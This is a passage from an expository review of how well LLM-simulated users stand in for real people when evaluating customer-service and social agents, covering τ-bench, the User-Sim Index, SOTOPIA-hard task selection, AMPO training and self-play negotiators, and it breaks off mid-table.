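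The human and simulated conversations differed in more than who played the customer. The participants' chat window showed some of the agent's intermediate steps, which τ-bench hides from simulated customers. The researchers also had GPT-5 screen the human conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role and answered the survey with reasonable care. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. Some real customers are careless, so the screening may have made people look more orderly than they are.

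### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues summarize how closely a simulator resembles people in a single number from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)] / 6.

D1 to D4 cover the customer's behavior: communication style, how the customer gives information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Eval measures how closely the model's survey answers match people's. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty.

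Each behavioral score is an average over several features, which a program counts using word lists and text patterns. If a feature has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, its score is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks," compared with 15.3% of people's. The score is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 47.6, where identical rates would score 100.

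The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two others. The column for people shows how closely the three groups of participants matched one another.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
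| Reactions to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Survey ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's success rates as well as the groups of participants matched one another, yet it was among the least human-like simulated customers overall. A developer who only wants to predict a success rate might therefore do well with an unrealistic simulator, at least for this agent. Similarly, *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that the most human-like simulator on τ-bench's successor wasn't consistently the best at reproducing outcomes.

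The index is also very sensitive to small differences in rare behaviors, because the Dice coefficient depends on the ratio of two rates. If people ask what the agent means in 0.8% of their turns and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0 on that feature. And because the formula compares averages, a simulator whose customers are all moderately polite can match a population with a mix of very polite and very curt people.

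### How the simulated customers behaved

The largest differences were in communication style. Three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273." GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences, beginning with "Sure!"

*Lost in Simulation* gives partial support from a separate experiment on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer. The simulated customers were polite in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. But their messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words compared with 11 to 15 across the groups of people, so not all simulated customers are long-winded.

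Simulators also supplied more details at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers or email addresses) per turn, while people gave 2.6. An agent doesn't need to ask for details if the opening message contains them all. In the conversation about Daiki's air purifier, the participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

The models differed from people in how they handled clarification. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%, while UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0%. UserLM-8B also used expressions of certainty such as "definitely" in 10.6% of turns, compared with 1.0% for people.

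The simulators were also more accommodating when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent couldn't match the customer's reservation to the trip that needed changing. The human participant replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add three bags to the other booking anyway. Overall, GPT-4o changed its approach or request in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people, and made fewer accusations.

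The evidence on error reactions is the weakest of the four because the program counted words in all turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. It treats "instead" as a sign of a changed approach, so it may count a customer who opens by asking for the same luggage "in red instead" as reacting to an error.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares the next message from a real user and a simulator after the same conversation. Real users pushed back more when the assistant had challenged their position than when it had endorsed it. The main GPT simulator's pushback varied far less between the two cases, and it tended to repeat its request. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users, so this fault depends on which model plays the user.

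### Fourteen points of extra success

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. A company that relied on that highest rate would expect 222 failures in every 1,000 conversations with people, but would get 364.

Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information, put up with errors and never get annoyed. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these behaviors one at a time. Participants may also have failed to follow their instructions. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributes 62.2% of those with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. A participant playing Mei Davis might forget to mention the office chair, while someone who owned the chair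 probably wouldn't. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect the difficulty of playing a customer from a script.

A low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic either. The agent did worse with all four specially trained simulators than with people, apparently because the simulators had trouble following complex instructions. UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

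The size of the gap also depends on which simulator and which people researchers compare. In *Lost in Simulation*, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and on 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 18 tasks that people also attempted, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers. This was close to its 50.6% success rate with white Americans who said they mostly spoke Standard American English, but about 11 points above its 39.4% rate with Black Americans who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

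### Satisfied customers with a reward of zero

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as efficiency and human-likeness. Language models answered the same survey about the same conversations. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined most closely, rated the agent as much more human-like than people did. The possible answers were "no," "partially" and "yes," and its average was 1.11 steps higher, over half the length of the scale. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

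The program's verdicts matched the customers' views no better. Customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of zero. They judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that earned a reward of one. Some of that 33% were probably correct refusals. A customer whose ticket can't be changed may report that the task failed for policy reasons, even though the agent did what the airline required.

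The program may be right even when customers disagree with it, because customers can't see the database. If the agent sends a refund to the wrong card and reports that everything is done, the customer will leave satisfied and find out later. A company would want to measure both whether customers were satisfied and whether the agent changed the right records.

The program's verdicts also have known faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) showed that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, or about 26 of the 165. It passes when the right response is to refuse and the task requires no particular information. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that a later release, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, some because their instructions were ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues used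 the same tasks for people and simulators, which reduces the effect of these faults on their comparison but doesn't eliminate it, because people and models may read an ambiguous instruction differently.

### Better prompts and more capable models

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers more realistic by changing the simulator's prompt. On 50 tasks, they instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

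| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite expressions | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing long dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Politeness and the timing of information improved, but other features got worse, and the index fell by more than six points, almost entirely because of reactions to errors and success rates. This was one prompt for one model, so it shows that fixing a simulator by hand is tricky but doesn't rule it out. *Lost in Simulation* tried a narrower change, only telling the simulator to be less polite, and also got mixed results. The simulator's success rates moved closer to those of Black Americans, Indians and Kenyans but further from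 those of white Americans and Nigerians.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a much better result from an automated search. A program writes ten customer personalities for each task, and simulated customers with those personalities talk to an agent. A classifier estimates how human the customers' behavior looks, and a second score measures how well the ten cover the range of behavior in Zhou and colleagues' human conversations. A language model then edits the program, and the cycle repeats. The resulting instructions are concrete, such as "answer only one requested field at a time."

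On retail tasks, the improved simulator raised the average of the four behavioral scores from 35.1 to 76.5, compared with 87.8 for people. Asking a model to invent ten personalities raised the average only to 37.2, and lowered it when airline tasks were included. In a blind test, annotators judged the improved simulator to be a person 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people. The blind test is more convincing evidence than the behavioral scores, because the search used to improve the simulator had optimized many of the features those scores measure. Neither result shows whether an agent would succeed as often with these simulated customers as with people.

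More capable models aren't reliably better at simulating customers. Zhou and colleagues compared each model's score on the index with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI's stronger models tended to be better simulators, with GPT-3.5 at 62.1 and GPT-5.1 at 73.5. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. One likely reason is that developers train these models to be clear, patient and polite assistants. The comparison doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

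### A better result with user profiles

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, reached a more favorable conclusion about simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers talked with nine assistants to get help with a math problem or to write a document. Each worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers then had GPT-4o take each worker's place as the user and rate the new conversations.

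The researchers tested whether simulated ratings ranked the assistants in the same order as human ratings. To reduce noise, they averaged each assistant's ratings at each of three difficulty levels or for each of three document types, which gave 27 averages per task. With an ordinary prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. When the simulator received a profile of the worker it was imitating, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

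The profiles included the length of the worker's messages, how the worker gave feedback and, for writing, the kind of document they wanted. In tutoring, the profiles shortened the simulator's average message from 89.5 words to 23.5, much closer to the workers' 15.5. A simulated tutoring session with a profile cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues' findings, because a simulator can rank assistants well and still make all of them look too good. But Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator was going to replay, and a developer testing a new assistant wouldn't have that conversation. A student who kept asking a poor tutor to explain things again would get the profile of someone who often asks for explanations. The profile could then contain information about how good the tutor was, which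 may explain some of the higher correlation. Taking each worker's profile from a conversation with a different assistant would be a fairer test.

The rankings are also easier to get right when some assistants are clearly worse. In document writing, people gave all the assistants similar ratings except for two small Phi-3 models. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for their interaction with the user in document writing, and the other, a Phi-3 model, scored 5.57. Such a test can identify a bad assistant, but it is little help in predicting which of two good ones people would prefer.

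### Role-players and real customers

Most of Zhou and colleagues' paid role-players spoke English as their main language. Like τ-bench's simulated customers, they had a goal from the start and no reason to doubt that they wanted it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer is supposed to stop only once its goal is met, so it can't decide against the purchase. Comparing it with these role-players can't show how much this matters, because they had no reason to change their minds either.

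Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, gave people more freedom. Forty participants shopped with Amazon's assistant Rufus, and a simulated "digital twin" of each participant repeated the tasks. The twins usually made the same decision as their participants about whether to buy something, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Even an accurate twin could choose a different product, because Amazon sells many similar ones and the same person might not choose the same one twice.

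Researchers can compare simulated customers with real ones when an agent is already in use. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screen Before You Serve*, with four versions of an agent that helps Brazilian customers of the bank Nubank with card deliveries. Real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of their conversations, compared with 22.4% for simulated customers. Even so, automatic judges picked the same best and worst versions from the simulated conversations as from the real ones, though the middle two changed places.

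The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The result also depended on the simulator, which was a commercial product that plans a range of customers and situations. GPT-5.6 Sol with a plain prompt ranked the best version last. Alcobaça and colleagues use simulation to choose candidates and then test them on real customers. In one such test, a model chosen this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 8.82 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that the screening was useful.

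Zhou and colleagues' main results also come from a single agent. They repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five of the simulators, and the simulators' ranking stayed much the same. But they had no human conversations with Gemini, so they compared its simulated customers with people who had talked to GPT-5.2. People might behave differently with an agent that asks fewer questions or makes different mistakes.

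Simulated users also differ from real ones outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. The τ-bench results are harder to extrapolate to open-ended social conversation, because τ-bench's customers want the agent to succeed and people in a social situation may not. A polite, forthcoming customer makes an agent's job easier, but a polite seller of an antique chair may still refuse to lower the price. The 14-point gap therefore can't be used to estimate how much simulation overstates a negotiator's performance.

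## Easy and hard scenarios

An agent's average score depends on the mix of tasks, and most of the tasks in a benchmark may be easy. Suppose that in 90 of 100 episodes, friends want roughly the same thing, and the other 10 are disputes like the sale of the antique chair. Agent A scores 9 in the friendly episodes and 3 in the disputes, so its average is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4. Agent B scores 8.5 and 7, for an average of 8.35. A developer who wanted a negotiator and went by the average would choose A, even though it scores four points lower than B in disputes.

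Reporting hard tasks separately solves this problem, but it requires deciding which tasks are hard. Sotopia and the τ-bench study discussed below both identified hard tasks from conversations between language models.

### The rule behind SOTOPIA-hard

Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks for SOTOPIA-hard with a formula. For each task, they estimated the best that any model could do as its average score plus three standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). They estimated the worst that GPT-4 could do as its average minus three standard deviations. If an estimate fell outside the scale, they moved it to the nearest end. For goal completion, this gives

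difficulty = min(10, highest *μ* + 3*σ* of any model) − max(0, *μ* − 3*σ* for GPT-4),

where *μ* is the average and *σ* the standard deviation. They kept the 20 tasks with the largest difference.

The lower estimate depends on how erratic GPT-4 was as well as on how badly it did. Suppose GPT-4 has played each of these three tasks four times, and the highest estimate for any model is always 10:

| Task | GPT-4's scores | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest estimate | Difficulty |
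|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 7, 7, 8 | 7 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Erratic | 2, 8, 9, 9 | 7 | 3.4 | 0 | 10 |
| Steady but weaker | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

GPT-4 averages 7 on both of the first two tasks, but the rule gives the erratic one the maximum difficulty because of a single bad episode. That ranks it as harder than the third task, on which GPT-4 reliably does worse. If every model scored about 5 on the third task, the highest estimate would drop to 7.4 and the difficulty to 4.9, so the rule would rank the task as the easiest of the three even though it was equally hard for all the models.

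GPT-4 played these tasks with several partners, including the weak MPT-30b-chat, so a wide spread in its results may come more from the partners than from GPT-4. Erratic results can still matter, since customers would notice an agent that fails one time in four.

### Twenty tasks, 14 scenarios or 70 tasks

Later papers give different sizes for SOTOPIA-hard. *SocialRL* (Wang and colleagues) describes it as a subset of 14 scenarios, while *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 70 hard tasks. The most likely explanation is that the original 20 tasks came from 14 scenarios and that later researchers ran each scenario with all five of its character pairs (14 × 5 = 70).

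If so, the rule selected only 20 of the 70 tasks. The other 50 are in the subset only because they share a scenario with a selected task, and they are probably somewhat easier. People averaged 6.15 on the original 20 tasks, so that score can't be fairly compared with later scores on "SOTOPIA-hard," even if the judge had stayed the same.

The difference also affects the earlier estimate that human partners accounted for about one point of GPT-4's drop. That estimate combined a score from the 14 scenarios with one from the 20 tasks. If the 20 tasks are harder, more of the drop is due to difficulty and less to the human partners.

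### An agent that chooses how much to reason

Wang, Li and colleagues trained small models to vary how much they reason before each reply. In the simplest of four modes, the model answers at once. In the second, it first infers what its partner intends. In the third, it also reviews the conversation and its goal, then chooses a strategy. In the fourth, it drafts several strategies and simulates how each would turn out.

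The small models first learned the four modes by imitating a larger one. The researchers then used a reinforcement learning method they call Adaptive Mode Policy Optimization, or AMPO. At a given point in a conversation, the model writes 16 replies, and a judge estimates how much closer each brings the character to its goal. Replies that stray from the required format or run too long earn less. How strongly training reinforces a reply depends on the sum of two comparisons:

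advantage = (the reply's reward relative to all 16) + (its mode's average reward relative to the other modes).

If all 16 replies earn the same reward, the second term favors the modes that use fewer words. The model can therefore learn to save its reasoning for situations where it helps.

These are the goal completion scores, with GPT-4o as the judge. In self-play, each agent talks with a copy of itself:

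| Agent | Self-play, all tasks | Self-play, hard tasks | With GPT-4o, all tasks | With GPT-4o, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 | 8.19 | 6.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.29 | 6.33 | 8.42 | 6.64 |
| OpenAI o1 | 7.93 | 5.69 | 8.09 | 6.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 6.99 | 5.11 | 7.68 | 6.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation only | 8.43 | 7.21 | 8.29 | 7.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMPO | 9.08 | 8.06 | 8.75 | 7.68 |

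With either kind of partner, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than GPT-4o on the full set of tasks but lower on the hard ones. This is a milder version of the reversal between agents A and B.

AMPO's advantage is also clearer on the hard tasks. On another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it beat a standard algorithm called GRPO in self-play by only 0.08 points across all 450 tasks, but by 0.41 points on the 70 hard ones. If every task counts equally in the overall average, the hard tasks account for roughly four-fifths of the total difference (70 × 0.41 out of 450 × 0.08), and the two methods were almost tied on the other 380.

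Additional reasoning also helped more on hard tasks. Agents trained to use only the fourth mode outscored those trained to use only the first by 0.31 points across all tasks and by 0.54 points on the hard ones.

AMPO's advantage over GPT-4o depends on the conversation partner. Wang and colleagues report that Llama trained with AMPO scored 15.6% higher than GPT-4o on the hard tasks (8.06 against 6.97), but each agent was talking with a copy of itself. When both talked with GPT-4o, the trained Llama scored 7.68, or 10% higher. Training raised Llama's score by 2.95 points in self-play but by only 1.47 with GPT-4o as the partner. In self-play, training also changes the partner, and a better partner can raise the score.

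Three annotators who compared pairs of episodes also preferred AMPO to the other training methods and found no evidence of reward hacking, though they only read the conversations.

The judge also affects how hard the subset looks. The Qwen agent trained with AMPO scored 1.10 points lower on the hard tasks when GPT-4o was the judge, 1.33 lower with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.50 lower with Llama-3.1-70B. All three judges ranked AMPO above GRPO.

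### Scores from 2026

Scores on SOTOPIA-hard are still well short of 10, but the papers that report them use different judges. Wang, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, the *SocialRL* study used a DeepSeek model, and Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat, so ranking their results together would be misleading. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, report that a 7-billion-parameter agent beat GPT-4o by 7.32% in average goal completion, but we can't tell from this average how much of the gain came from hard tasks.

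In *SocialRL*, which has the most recent of these scores (September 2026), the hard subset still separates strong agents from weaker ones, but not always better than the full set does. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, GPT-5.5 led the trained Qwen3-8B by 1.03 points across all scenarios (8.22 to 7.19) and by 1.01 on the hard ones (6.95 to 5.94). The hard subset therefore added nothing to this comparison, although it had added a lot to the one between AMPO and GRPO.

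Wang and colleagues' training method raised goal scores less on the hard scenarios (0.71 points) than across all scenarios (0.93 points), averaged over four small models and four partners.

The hard scenarios may not be hard if the partner is accommodating. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.11 points lower on them than on the full set when its partner was Qwen3-8B, but 1.27 points lower when its partner was another copy of itself. A developer who tests on hard scenarios with a weak partner could therefore conclude that the agent handles conflict well, even though it has encountered very little.

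### Tasks that look hard by chance

The reason a subset of tasks looked hard determines whether an agent's score on it is closer than the overall average to how the agent would do with people. Researchers often treat a low score on a hard subset as a correction to an average that makes the agent look too good.

One possible reason is bad luck. Suppose GPT-4 were equally good at all 450 Sotopia tasks, with a true average of 7.6, and its measured score on each task varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The 20 lowest scores would average about 5.5, and a researcher might conclude that those tasks were hard. If GPT-4 played those 20 tasks again, it would average about 7.6. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

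Sotopia's scores contain such noise. Weak partners can spoil an episode, and Wang, Chong and colleagues point out that a judge may give different scores to nearly identical dialogues. Their training method doesn't reward goal progress when the scores of alternative replies are too close for the difference to be reliable. The formula for SOTOPIA-hard favors tasks with erratic scores, so it is especially likely to pick up noise.

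But chance can't fully explain the low scores on the hard tasks. Every agent in the AMPO table did worse on them, even though none of those agents' scores had influenced which tasks were selected. Zhou and colleagues also ran new episodes when they tested people and GPT-4 on the 20 tasks, so bad luck in the original runs didn't lower GPT-4's score in that test. The choice of tasks still favored people, however.

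A task can also be hard in simulation for a reason that doesn't apply to people. Two models may exchange compliments until they run out of turns, while a person would get to the point. Another task may be easy in simulation because the simulated partner remembers every detail of its instructions. Researchers have to give people tasks at several levels of simulated difficulty to find out how common such tasks are.

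### Eighteen shopping tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* used tasks of varying difficulty from τ-bench's online shop. The researchers first ran each of the 115 retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, and grouped the tasks into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five. They then picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all, and removed names and personality traits from the instructions.

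Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customers, with GPT-4o still as the agent. Each participant did two tasks from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. Most groups had about 40 people.

In one of the hardest tasks, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants the 1,000 ml bottle from another recent order instead, in a different material if necessary. In a moderately difficult task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, after hearing all the options and prices, and chooses the most expensive. The customer also wants to exchange a garden hose.

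Because the researchers picked equal numbers of tasks from each level, the agent's success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With American participants, it was 45.2%. The averages are less than five points apart, but the results at particular levels differed much more:

| Simulated success | Success with Americans | Simulator's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (hardest) | 30.8% | 30.8 points too low |
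| 60% (moderate) | 39.0% | 21.0 points too high |

Across all six levels, the typical gap, or expected calibration error, was 15.1 points. This was much larger than the gap between the averages, where errors in opposite directions partly canceled out.

On these tasks, the hard subset didn't expose the simulator's overestimation of the agent's success, which occurred on the moderate tasks. A developer who used the simulator to test only the hardest level would have expected the agent to fail every time, but it succeeded in almost a third of its conversations with Americans at that level. In the other three countries, the simulator also consistently overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

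Human customers caused more of the failures than simulated ones did, which may partly explain why the two kinds of difficulty differ. Simulated difficulty may mostly reflect how hard a task is for the agent. With people, difficulty also depends on how easily a customer can forget or misread part of the instructions, and the skateboard task gives the customer a lot to remember.

### How much five runs can show

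Part of this pattern would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At the hardest level, the simulated success rate is 0%, so any success with people counts as underestimation.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If all true success rates from 0 to 100% are equally common, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected success rate of

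(*k* + 1) / 7

in the next run. That is 14% for tasks with no successes and 57% for tasks with three. Repeating the simulation would therefore be expected to close almost half of the 30.8-point gap on the hardest tasks, but only about 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. The overestimation of moderate tasks is the firmer finding, though it rests on only three tasks.

The same caution applies to the test with a less polite simulated customer. With the new prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. On the same assumption about success rates, repeating the runs with the original prompt would also move about 11, because five runs per task are so few. The researchers took the result as a sign that difficulty is sensitive to the prompt, but it is weak evidence that politeness changes which tasks are hard. It is a good reason to run each task more than five times before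 calling it hard.

Changing the model that played the customer had a clearer effect. Rates differed by almost 9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking in between. That is well above the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points. Newer models may have been trained on τ-bench's tasks, so their higher rates don't necessarily mean that they play more cooperative customers.

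### Dialect, age and country

The simulator's accuracy also depended on which people it stood in for. The table splits white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) by age, and adds the other three countries:

| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
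| | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American groups grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain. The agent also chose the right action but got its details wrong in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' conversations, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The study can't show whether the wording of the messages caused the difference, because dialect and race varied together.

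For speakers of Standard American English, the agent's overall success rate almost exactly matched the simulated one, but the calibration error was still 11.7 points. That is only slightly worse than the error of about 9 points that, by the rough calculation above, five runs per task would produce even with a perfect simulator. The error for AAVE speakers was 20.3 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Both groups did the same 18 tasks, so imprecise difficulty levels can't easily explain the difference between their errors.

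Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria didn't differ significantly from those of young Americans. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, increased it for Kenyans by 8.6, and made almost no difference for Nigerians.

### Choosing hard tasks for a purpose

A hard subset is useful for comparing agents that already do well on most tasks, if they all face the same capable partner and the same judge. It can show that one agent gives in too easily or that extra reasoning helps in disputes. Developers can't treat scores on it as a cautious estimate of success with people, because the scenarios may be easier or harder in simulation than with people.

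It would be better to choose the hard tasks using results from people as well as simulators. Researchers could run each candidate task many times with several simulators, then have a varied group of people try some tasks from every difficulty level. The hard subset would consist of the tasks that people and agents fail together, and researchers would score it on new runs. For Sotopia, this would mean also pairing people with agents on the easier tasks, where agents could still have weaknesses that appear only with people.

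## Negotiators trained in self-play and tested against people

The agents trained on Sotopia both practiced and were tested with language models. Some researchers have gone further with negotiation games, where a program can count each side's points and a person can play against the agent. Most of the agents in this section learned through self-play, practicing with copies of themselves. Self-play has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any person, but the mathematical guarantee behind it doesn't apply to most conversations.

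### The guarantee for competitive games

Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let *R*(*μ*, *ν*) be the agent's average payoff when it plays strategy *μ* and its opponent plays *ν*. The minimax theorem, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is that

max*μ* min*ν* *R*(*μ*, *ν*) = min*ν* max*μ* *R*(*μ*, *ν*).

The left side is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself, whatever its opponent does. The right side is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold the agent to. The two are equal, and this number is called the value of the game. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy gets at least this value on average against anyone, including people who play nothing like its training partners.

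Self-play reaches such a strategy only under suitable conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, if each new copy of an agent learns to beat the previous one, the copies switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each copy always makes the same move, so anyone who notices can beat it every time. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) uses this game to show why an agent sometimes has to randomize. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the average of the strategies over time can converge even when the latest strategy keeps cycling. In rock-paper-scissors, the average plays each move a third of the time, which nobody can exploit.

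Haggling over the antique chair isn't zero-sum, because both sides lose if the sale falls through. No procedure reaches an equilibrium in every game of this kind. Even an equilibrium strategy would protect the agent only if its partner played its side of the same equilibrium.

### A convention that people don't share

Deal or No Deal, a game used in several of the studies below, provides a simple example. Two players discuss how to divide some books, hats and balls, and then each privately fills in a form. The deal counts only if the two forms add up to all the items. Suppose the players have agreed on an uneven split, and each can list either the items they are taking or the items their partner is taking. In this simplified version, both score 1 if the forms fit and 0 if they don't:

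| | Partner lists own items | Partner lists the other player's items |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lists own items | 1 | 0 |
| Agent lists the partner's items | 0 | 1 |

Suppose copies of the agent list the partner's items with probability *p*. A copy that lists the partner's items matches with probability *p*, and one that lists its own matches with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* starts at 0.6, listing the partner's items earns more, so training makes it more common until *p* reaches 1. If *p* starts at 0.4, *p* falls to 0. In both cases, the trained copies always match and score 1.

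Suppose that people list their own items 90% of the time. An agent that has learned this convention scores 0.9 with people, and one that has learned the opposite scores 0.1. Both score perfectly in self-play, so their self-play scores don't distinguish them. More self-play wouldn't help, because once the copies match, neither can gain by changing its behavior, as *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) points out.

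In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied a similar game with ten levers. Two players score 1 point if they pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained in self-play settled on one of the nine better levers, but agents from separate training runs chose different ones and failed to coordinate. The researchers then randomly relabeled the nine equivalent levers for each player during training. Because the agents could no longer rely on an arbitrary choice, they settled on the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

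In the board game Diplomacy, the success of self-play has depended on the kind of game. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), an agent called DORA learned a version without messages purely through self-play and became superhuman in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, where players also need to cooperate, a single DORA agent did no better than average among agents trained on human games. But a single human-style agent among DORA agents lost badly, so DORA's average result came from having learned to play with other DORA agents, not from general weakness. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes how to remedy this by penalizing an agent for straying too far from how people play.

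### Three early tests with people

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues introduced the game with the books, hats and balls in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a small model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to improve one copy of the model while it negotiated with another. When they updated both copies, the language drifted from human English, so they kept the partner fixed. A third version also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible reply.

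| Agent | Score with the imitation model (out of 10) | Deals with the imitation model | Score with people | Deals with people | Points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
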